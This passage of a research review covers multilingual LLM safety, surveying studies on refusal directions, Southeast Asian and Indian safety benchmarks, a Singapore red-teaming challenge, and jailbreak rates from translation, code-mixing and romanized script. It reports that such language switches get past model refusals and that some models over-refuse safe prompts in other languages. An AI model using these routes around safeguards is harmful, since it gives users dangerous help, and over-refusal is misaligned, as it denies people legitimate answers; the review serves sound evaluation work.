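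The silhouette scores for every language come from layer 30, where the English direction works best, but harmful and harmless prompts in other languages may be easier to tell apart at other layers. The Bashkir direction had almost no similarity to the English one at layer 30 but was more similar at around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 20 to 25.

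### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to suit local contexts. The team then calculated how much of the English refusal direction was present in each language:

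share retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot product multiplies the two directions number by number and adds up the results. The share is 100% if the directions are identical, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing ways. For direct translations in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was under 10% in 11 of 12 language-model pairs and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Its difference between harmful and harmless prompts pointed partly in the English direction but was about 60% as large as in English.

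These low figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Oppong and colleagues argue that no suitable control language exists for models of this size (7 to 8 billion weights). Thai or German would probably have worked, since Wang and colleagues found that similar models usually refuse in both. The study also measured activations without intervening on them, so it shows only a correlation. Words were split into many tokens, especially in Amharic, which may also have distorted the measurements.

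### Burmese and Khmer

The closest study for Southeast Asia challenges the idea that models fail to recognize harm in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Burmese and Khmer, and tested three open models. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models refused:

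| Language | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Thai | 81.5% | 92.8% | 71.3% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |

Refusal rates in Thai were fairly close to those in English in two of the three models, but rates in Burmese and Khmer were much lower in all three. An automatic judge graded the answers, and a human check of 600 responses found that it tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be even lower.

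Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and even the weakest results were well above that. The models' activations thus contained information about harm in many cases where the models did not refuse.

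This does not necessarily contradict the low silhouette scores. A silhouette score uses distances across all of a model's thousands of activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Two groups can overlap on most of them and still be easy to rank along one direction. The low scores for Bashkir and Tajik therefore don't show whether Qwen recognizes harm in those languages.

In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored above harmless ones, but lower than they did in English, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. In the earlier example, this would be like harmful prompts averaging 4.5 and harmless ones 1, with little spread. A threshold of 5 would miss most of the harmful prompts, but a threshold of 3 would separate the two groups well.

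To test this, the team built a classifier from high-resource data and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They strengthened the direction on prompts the classifier labelled harmful and removed it from the rest. Across six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 13%. In Khmer, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 31% to 74%, but its refusals of harmless ones also doubled, to 16%.

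Of Gemma's remaining failures, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed. Of Qwen's, 68% were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model answered anyway, even with the direction strengthened. So better recognition of harm would help Gemma more than Qwen.

Kompella and Mahajan found a similar gap between recognition and refusal in Sarvam-30B. In its middle layers, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in English and the five Indian languages (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The model produces the refusal in later layers, which are more specific to each language. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The sets of experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last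 layer. Strengthening the shared direction in the middle layers made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had answered before, and only 4% of the harmless ones.

PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are everyday instructions, so a model could distinguish them from requests about bombs or fraud by topic alone, without recognizing harmful intent. In the Indian study, Kompella and Mahajan paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one, so topic is a less likely explanation for their results. But Sarvam was built for Indian languages, so it may share more of its representations between those languages and English than a general model shares between English and Burmese.

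Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of the prompts. With at most one harmful and one harmless example from each language, the best classifiers for Qwen and Gemma averaged about 90% accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, while Llama's reached 71%. The harmless prompts were again everyday instructions, so the test may have been easier than real use.

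Minangkabau, from West Sumatra, has several million speakers, but no comparable study appears to exist for Southeast Asia's smaller languages, such as Mentawai, spoken on islands off West Sumatra. A model may not understand a request in such a language well enough for its activations to reflect that the request is harmful.

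## The view that harms are local and need local rules

A model could refuse everything in Thai that it refuses in English and still serve people in Thailand badly. English safety data covers bombs, fraud and child abuse, which are harmful anywhere. It contains much less about Thai slurs, the etiquette around Buddhist monks, or a false rumour that matters only in Chiang Mai. The third group of researchers therefore wants developers to involve people from each place in deciding what a model should refuse there.

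If this view is right, models trained on English rules should miss some local harms and block some harmless local requests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both. One prompt asks for a post insisting that Thailand's sky lantern festival does not disturb flights. Lanterns can drift into the path of aircraft, and Thai annotators judged the request harmful, but Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled it safe. The same model flagged a request for a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch monks without asking, although the annotators judged that request harmless.

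Vocabulary can cause the second kind of error too. Another prompt is a question about where to watch shows by "ladyboys" in Chonburi, the Thai province that includes Pattaya. These cabarets are an ordinary tourist attraction, and the Thai version of the question uses a politer term. But the English word offends many people elsewhere, so a filter built on English slurs might block the question.

### How SEA-SafeguardBench separates language from culture

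The benchmark contains 21,640 samples, made up of 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, in English and seven other languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Models must label each sample safe or harmful, as a guard model does. Fifty native speakers wrote, corrected or labelled the material. All were university students who had passed a trial round. Fifteen spoke Thai and only three spoke Filipino. The team found no qualified annotators for Cambodia, Laos, Brunei or East Timor.

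The general subset has little content specific to the region. It consists of 600 prompts with responses, taken from three English benchmarks. The team translated them with Google Translate, and annotators then rewrote every translation because machine translation can distort the wording that makes a prompt harmful.

For the in-the-wild subset, annotators picked 1,338 topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods and public figures. They wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one safe and one harmful, in English and their own language.

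The content-generation subset starts from things that people should not do in a particular country. The team generated English requests to promote or explain these acts, GPT-4o wrote the responses, and translators put both into the local language. Four annotators labelled each item safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" meant that the item might upset some people without hurting anyone, and the team also used this label when there was no clear majority among the annotators.

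Every local prompt also exists in English, so the benchmark can be used to separate difficulty caused by the language from difficulty caused by the content. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial moderation services, which scored each prompt for how likely it was to be harmful. With scores like these, a system flags every prompt above a chosen cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the system flags. The team measured the area under the curve of precision against recall, across all cut-offs. A system scores 100 if it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A system that ranks prompts at random scores about the same as the percentage of prompts that are harmful.

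These are the average scores of all 24 systems on prompts:

| Subset | Share of prompts that are harmful | English | The seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| In-the-wild | 50% | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Content generation | 22% | 51.7 | 46.1 |

Switching from English to a regional language lowers scores by 5 or 6 points in every subset. Switching from general prompts to content generation lowers them by about 36 points, even when all the prompts are in English. The systems did best on the in-the-wild prompts, which annotators had made clearly safe or clearly harmful, so local names and festivals are not the problem in themselves.

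Most of the 36-point gap comes from how Tasawong and colleagues scored sensitive prompts, so it doesn't establish that culture matters about six times as much as language. These prompts make up 52% of the content-generation subset, and the team counted them as safe, so a system lost points for ranking them alongside the harmful ones. Counting them as safe also left few harmful prompts, which lowers the score that random ranking would get. In the English results the team published without the sensitive prompts, the average rises from 52 to 81, about 7 points below the general subset, and GPT-4o's false-alarm rate falls from 21% to under 6%.

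In English, then, the systems can usually tell a plainly harmful local request from an acceptable one. They have more trouble with requests that people in the country disagree about. Tasawong and colleagues argue that these sensitive cases are central to cultural safety and so belong in the score. That is reasonable, but it makes the scores depend on the team's policy choice to count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

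The annotators' disagreement limits how well any system could do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.45 for prompts and 0.34 for responses with all three labels. With only two labels, safe and harmful, agreement on prompts rose to 0.71.

### Scores by language

The general subset has the same 600 prompts in every language, so it gives the fairest comparison between them. Burmese and Tamil were the hardest for the systems overall, as these three show:

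| Language | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Indonesian | 93.8 | 91.6 | 85.7 |
| Vietnamese | 93.7 | 92.1 | 85.6 |
| Malay | 93.5 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Tagalog | 93.4 | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| Thai | 91.9 | 91.6 | 83.1 |
| Tamil | 91.5 | 90.6 | 71.3 |
| Burmese | 88.3 | 85.7 | 58.3 |

OpenAI's moderation service did no better than chance in Burmese, and it caught none of the 349 harmful prompts at the cut-off used. Scores were also very low on 215 English prompts about Myanmar, but only 8 of those were harmful, which is too few for a reliable result.

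Telling a model to consider the country's norms did not help much. For content-generation prompts in the regional languages, this instruction raised SEA-LION v4's score by 7.3 points but slightly lowered those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Tasawong and colleagues think SEA-LION benefited because its pretraining included a lot of text from the region. If so, a written rule helps only when the model's training has already covered the local background, although a comparison of three models can't establish this. Another approach is to train guard models on regional data. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improves detection of regionally sensitive content.

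### Hate speech in Singapore's languages

Singaporeans speak several languages, including Singlish, a creole based largely on English. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) built a test called SGToxicGuard from hateful statements, many containing local slurs. They gave six models three tasks: reply to a hateful remark; complete a hateful sentence by choosing a group, or decline to choose; and turn a hateful statement into a social media post. GPT-4o mini judged the replies and posts.

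Most models replied safely to hateful remarks. They did much worse when asked to write posts. These are the shares of posts that were hateful:

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | under 1% | 36% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10% | 18% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| SeaLLM v3 (7B) | 9% | 60% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
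| Mistral (7B) | 12% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 33% | 54% | 75% | 70% | 57% |

Hu and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of training data. But Singlish takes much of its vocabulary from English, and every model except SEA-LION was far less safe in Singlish than in English. SEA-LION's rate of unsafe responses rose by only 7 points. Llama 3.1 did worst in Chinese, which has plenty of text. Both results suggest that local content matters as well as the amount of data. However, the English statements seem to come from HateCheck, an earlier English test, and the others from a version adapted to Singapore. The content changes along with the language, so these results can't be used to separate the effect of local content from that of data quantity.

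The two regional models were not reliably safer. SeaLLM gave hateful replies to 15% of remarks in Tamil, the highest rate of any model in the basic version of that task. When the prompt also included two examples of hateful replies, SEA-LION's rate in Chinese rose from 1% to 62%.

### Writing Indonesian rules into a test

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) adds seven Indonesia-specific types of harm to an existing English list. They include ethnic stereotypes, insults to religion, one-sided accounts of disputed history, presenting the supernatural as proven science, and advocating that a region secede from Indonesia. Of the 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian, 1,042 concern these local harms. The team wrote 321 of those by hand, had a language model produce variations, and checked every one.

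They then prepared 500 of the prompts in five varieties, and native speakers corrected the machine-written versions. GPT-4o judged the answers using a list of questions for each type of harm. The table gives the unsafe-response rates of five of the ten models. A dash means the team did not test the model in that language.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
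|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |

SahabatAI is an Indonesian model built on Google's Gemma 2. Google's own version gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of the formal Indonesian prompts, about a third of SahabatAI's rate. More training on local text evidently does not teach a model local rules, and may weaken its original safeguards.

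Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 refused only 6% to 16% of IndoSafety's prompts, yet Azmi and colleagues judged no more than 20% of the same models' answers unsafe in either variety of Indonesian. The judge must therefore have accepted most of the answers that weren't refusals. For many local subjects, a refusal isn't the best response. On a disputed historical event, for instance, Azmi and colleagues want a model to say that several interpretations exist.

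The most encouraging result came from fine-tuning Sailor2 on the 2,014 remaining prompts, all in formal Indonesian, with safe answers written by GPT-4o. Its unsafe-response rate fell from 40% to 7% in formal Indonesian and from 39% to 9% in Javanese. Of the 123 Javanese prompts about harms specific to Indonesia, it answered 60 unsafely before the training and 15 after. So even local rules can transfer, at least between related languages whose speakers share a country. However, the test and training prompts came from the same collection, and the team did not check whether Sailor2 had begun to refuse harmless questions about religion or history.

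### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Benchmarks contain only the harms their authors thought of. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tried a more open approach, inviting people from across Asia to look for stereotypes in the output of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person event for 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, followed by an online round with 308 participants from seven countries.

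The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. Annotators accepted 1,335 examples of bias from the in-person event and 1,887 from the online round. Of the accepted in-person examples, 86% took only one prompt.

One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. Nothing in the dialogue is offensive on its surface, so to see the stereotype a reader has to know which group each name belongs to and which vices Singaporeans associate with each group.

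The experts also voted on which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries. Indian participants put caste first, a category missing from the American benchmark that IMDA had started from. Vietnamese participants included age, but they were concerned about prejudice against the young, since people there tend to regard their elders as wiser.

Annotators accepted 67% of the examples submitted in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but warns that other factors may have contributed. The percentages don't measure how often the models produced biased text, because they count only responses that a participant had flagged. The graders also differed between languages. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English examples, while each country's annotator graded those in its language. Local annotators may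 have recognized more of the stereotypes or applied a lower threshold.

### Who decides what is harmful

Critics of local rules worry about who would write them. A government could describe criticism of itself as a local harm, and a majority could do the same with the beliefs or identity of a minority. The warning from Lucas and colleagues about government censorship applies here too.

Some of the new tests already contain rules of this kind. IndoSafety's rules say a model should refuse to advocate separatism. Indonesian courts have jailed people in Papua for raising the flag of the independence movement, so this rule favours the state in an ongoing political dispute. The SEA-SafeguardBench guidelines asked annotators to consider what was appropriate in their country "in terms of tradition and regulation", which allows a restrictive law to define harm. One request in its Myanmar data was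 for a blog post arguing that people may criticize Buddhism or other religious beliefs. The annotators called the request "obviously harmful". Llama Guard 3 labelled it safe, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. Many defenders of free expression would say the "safe" label was correct.

A common reply is that communities, not only governments, should define harm. English rules also reflect the values of the people who wrote them, and IMDA notes that most bias testing focuses on North America and Western Europe. It recommends consulting people in each country about where to set the threshold for harm. All three Southeast Asian benchmarks relied on native speakers or local researchers, not officials.

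But consulting a community does not guarantee protection for everyone in it. In IMDA's vote, neither sexual orientation nor disability was among the top three concerns in any of the nine countries, and neither had its own category in the challenge. Yet Indonesian participants reported that people there associate gay and transgender people with AIDS and immorality. Who is consulted also matters. Partner institutes, some of them state bodies, helped select IMDA's experts, and the students who labelled SEA-SafeguardBench can't speak for every religion, region and social class in their countries.

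One partial solution is to record disagreement among annotators instead of settling it by a vote. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. Insulting the monarchy is a crime in Thailand, but Tasawong and colleagues note that criticizing it is not. Their "sensitive" label records this disagreement, and a developer could have the model answer carefully in such cases. Treating all such criticism as harmful would hide the disagreement and adopt the stricter view.

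The dispute also affects less of the evidence than it seems to. The dialogue between the prisoners breaks a rule against ethnic stereotypes that English safety policies already contain, but the model needed local knowledge to apply it. The same is true of local slurs and false claims about sky lanterns. Teaching a model to recognize these harms gives no government new power over political speech. The censorship objection is much stronger against rules on separatism or criticism of religion, where people disagree about whether the speech is harmful.

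## Whether current models are less safe in Asian languages

MultiJail's first results, from 2023, showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were less safe in nine other languages than in English. Not all newer models follow that pattern. When Stanford researchers ran the same prompts on 16 later models, OpenAI's and Google's models were each least safe in a language other than English, but every version of xAI's Grok was least safe in English.

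### A second run of MultiJail

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all 315 MultiJail prompts in all ten languages. Five of the ten are East or Southeast Asian: Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese. Most of the models were small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore apply more to models like these than to the strongest ones available now.

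A model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The team ran most of the models at four temperatures, for 61 configurations in all, and sent every prompt to each configuration ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded each response from 1 (step-by-step help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the team counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

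| Family | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate over all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

Temperature made little difference, so counting the 16 models is fairer than counting the 61 configurations. Six of the 16 models were least safe in English, and four of those six were versions of Grok.

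Grok gave so many unsafe answers in English that English was the least safe language in the pooled results, even though 39 of the 61 configurations did worse in some other language. Averaged over all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The Grok versions that reason before answering were much safer, but they also did worse in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%).

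OpenAI's models have probably become safer since 2023. ChatGPT averaged 10.2% that year in the nine languages other than English, compared with 4.2% to 6.6% for the newer GPT models. The two tests used different automatic judges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate in the Gemini family and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude 3 Haiku.

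### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe answer in Javanese can have several causes. The model may have weak safeguards in every language, or only in Javanese. The request may be hard to recognize as harmful, or its translation may have lost the one alarming word. To separate some of these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Model configurations take the place of pupils, prompts take the place of questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

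P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

As in preference training, σ is the logistic function.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
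| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

Suppose an invented model has θ = 1 and δ = 0, and an easy prompt has β = −1 and α = 1. In English the sum in the brackets is 1 − (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model responds safely 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.3, the sum falls to 1.7 and the probability to 0.85. If the prompt also has τ = 1.5 in that language, the sum falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. An ordinary test would show only the total drop of 33 points. Under the formula, about 3 of those points come from the language in general and 30 from this prompt. The difference matters because a developer could deal with a single prompt by correcting its translation or adding training examples on its subject, but would need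 much broader work to fix a language in which everything is harder.

The formula can't separate γ from τ without further assumptions, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. The team therefore picked the 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most of the other gaps were small too. In simulations that imitated the real data, between 3% and 27% of the prompts picked this way did have gaps, depending on how common gaps were. The estimate of a prompt's total difficulty in Thai is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how that difficulty divides between γ and τ.

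Measured by δ, GPT and Claude models were on average less safe in other languages than in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were safer in other languages.

### Javanese and the prompts that fail only in translation

Javanese had the most prompt-specific failures. Excluding the 40 fixed prompts, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, even after adjusting for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, including Thai, Vietnamese, Korean and Chinese. A model can therefore be reasonably safe on average in Javanese and still answer particular requests that it reliably refuses in English.

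Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft and weapons. The theft finding, unlike the weapons one, depends heavily on one prompt about stealing a car. That prompt has the five largest values of τ, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese and Korean, and the Bengali translation turned the prompt into a question about warming up a car. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.0, but without this prompt the average is about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm.

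Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ overall (the correlation was about −0.1). Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings correlated even more weakly with τ. But few translations were bad, and a correlation over all prompts can hide a large effect on a few of them. The average τ was 0.58 for the 40 worst translations and 0.13 for the good ones. No native speaker rated the translations into Javanese, where the gaps were largest.

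Some of the remaining gaps may come from cultural differences. The native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a Thai speaker would not easily see the danger in a request for the home address of a partner at an American investment firm.

In low-resource languages, more prompts also got both safe and unsafe responses from the same model. Tests that send each prompt once can easily miss these prompts. If a model answers a request unsafely one time in ten, a person who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

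The team then hid all the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the formula assigned the safe one a higher probability 87.5% of the time. This could partly help with a language that has no safety tests, such as Mentawai. But τ can't be estimated without results in that language, so the formula would miss the prompts that fail only in Mentawai.

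### Whether the English reversal is real

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok only seemed safer in languages such as Javanese because it understood them less well. They had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses in English and the three low-resource languages, and it found them in 4% of the Javanese responses and under 2% of the others. Without those responses, Grok's unsafe-response rate was still lower in Javanese (16%) than in English (22%), so incomprehension of this kind doesn't explain the reversal. But the audit counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so it would have missed any case where Grok refused because of one alarming word and understood nothing else.

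Outside Asia, some models appear safer in another language than in English because they understand the prompts poorly. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Cohere's Aya 101 had an unsafe-response rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%. GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate, by contrast, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

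The Stanford team has no explanation for Grok's reversal. One possibility is that a model with weak safety training is no more cautious in English than in other languages, so it gives the most harmful help in the language it knows best. Grok's non-reasoning versions fit this account, since they answered 35% of the English requests unsafely. DeepSeek does not, because its overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. But that is roughly nine prompts in each language, so a few different answers could change how its languages rank.

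The prompts may also work best in English because English speakers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would affect all models, yet the GPT and Gemini models showed no reversal. Their point is fair but not conclusive, because a well-phrased English prompt might get past weak safeguards and still fail against strong ones.

On a second dataset, XSafety, a similar number of configurations (22 of 53) were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones. Whether a model is least safe in English evidently depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the developer.

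### Ten models in 79 languages

A much broader test gives more support to the view that English safety training leaves other languages exposed. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure leaves out requests that a model already answered unsafely in English:

bypass rate = (requests safe in English but unsafe in translation) / (requests safe in English)

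The average rate across languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model. For example, if a model handled 90 of 100 requests safely in English, a rate of 30% would mean it answered 27 of those 90 unsafely in translation.

This measure counts only the requests that a model answers safely in English but unsafely in translation, so it does not show how much less safe the model is outside English. A model that gives unsafe answers to a random 20% of requests in every language is equally safe in all of them, but it would have a bypass rate of 20%. Out of 100 requests, it would answer 80 safely in English, and about 16 of those would get an unsafe answer in translation. About 16 of the 20 requests it answered unsafely in English would get a safe answer in translation, but the bypass rate does not include these. Grok would have a positive bypass rate in Javanese even though it was safer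 in Javanese than in English.

The rates also don't give a reliable ranking of models. Migone calculated them from the same responses in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

The research comes from Welo Data, a division of the language-services firm Welocalize that sells multilingual safety evaluation to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A conference notice from the company (Welo Data, 2026) lists Migone as the speaker presenting the research. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) describes what appears to be the same study, with 210,000 responses, and reports the ordinary difference in unsafe-response rates, which is easier to interpret. Translation raised the rate by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models, by 6 to 9 points in others, and by less than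 6 in a few that were unsafe in every language.

The gaps were relatively small in Austronesian languages, the family that includes Javanese, Tagalog and Māori, and largest in two African families, Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan. But this ranking is doubtful because the team used machine translation, which can break down in languages with little text. Migone acknowledges that degenerate translations could explain the order that the models share. The differences between models in how they handled the families remained after every control.

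Welo Data also runs a public leaderboard of nine models in 51 languages, including Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Tamil. Every model was less safe outside English, but the company chose the 50 prompts "to maximize the gap" between English and low-resource languages, and favoured low-resource languages where the gap was already large. The results can therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. The leaderboard's page states that unsafe responses were four to five times as frequent in low-resource languages across the models tested, but the company's 2025 account gave that figure only for "some cases".

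### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Many people in the region don't write in one standard language. Filipinos often mix Tagalog with English, for example, and some Thai and Khmer speakers type their languages in Latin letters. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested whether writing like this weakens refusals. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse) on 385 harmful requests from AdvBench in 18 languages. The tests used ordinary machine translations, code-mixed versions, versions in another script, and versions machine-translated several times. The languages include Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian and Javanese, but none from mainland Southeast Asia.

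With ordinary translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the languages with the most text, and over 70% in the two groups with less text. Indonesian is in one of those two groups, but its rate could be far from the average. The same group includes Hindi, where Llama's rate was only 15%, and Swahili, where Qwen and Aya reached about 95%.

Changing the script had the largest effect. Aya failed to refuse 14% of requests in ordinary Korean and 98% in Korean written in Latin letters. Llama failed to refuse 97% of requests in romanized Chinese. These figures count every response other than a refusal as unsafe, even if the model misread the romanized text and answered a different question. The team checked that responses were long enough and in a plausible language, but not whether they addressed the request.

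The results for Yoruba suggest a further problem with this part of the test. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little except the accents and other marks. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of requests in ordinary Yoruba but refused every request in the romanized version. Accents carry meaning in Yoruba, but losing them seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

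Code-mixing had a more consistent effect across languages than full translation. It got past Llama's refusals less often than full translation in the lowest-resource languages (82% against 100% in Yoruba, and 85% against 97% in Zulu), but it often worked in high-resource languages, where full translation seldom did. The mixed prompts were made by software that translated selected words and left the rest in English. Bilingual people don't normally write this way, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary conversation in Taglish or Singlish.

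Ifebi and colleagues also found that in languages such as Indonesian and Hindi, a simple classifier could usually tell harmful from harmless prompts using the models' activations, even under conditions in which the models often failed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues had found the same in most of the low-resource languages they tested. The evidence from Ifebi and colleagues is somewhat stronger because they paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length.

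The leading developers treat these weaknesses as a real risk. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, and singles out lower-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) and cyber risks.

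### How the definition of "unsafe" changes the answer

Several teams have tested Llama 3.1 (8B) in Yoruba, and their results differ widely. Ifebi and colleagues found that it refused none of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' work on the refusal direction also counted compliance and found a rate of 83%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used a guard model, which labelled roughly 7% to 11% of the answers unsafe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that the rate of unsafe answers was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, because the model understood Yoruba so badly.

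The tests used different prompts, but they probably differ more in what they counted. Llama seldom refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, but it also seldom gives useful help with them. A test that counts missing refusals will therefore show a very large gap between Yoruba and English, while one that counts harmful content will show a small gap or none.

The same doubt applies to the low refusal rates in Burmese and Khmer, because Aziz and colleagues did not show that the answers the models gave instead of refusing would have helped anyone do harm.

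*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a small direct test of harmful content in which Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 5 of 75 requests in Tagalog and none of the 75 in English. Five cases are too few to rule out chance. Across all five languages other than English, however, it gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 requests, which makes a real difference between English and the other languages much more likely.

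A model that gives few unsafe responses may also refuse many safe prompts. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested the same safe and unsafe prompts in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. This is better evidence of over-refusal than Lucas and colleagues had for their "dual curse", although Qwen2.5 showed only the over-refusal half of it.

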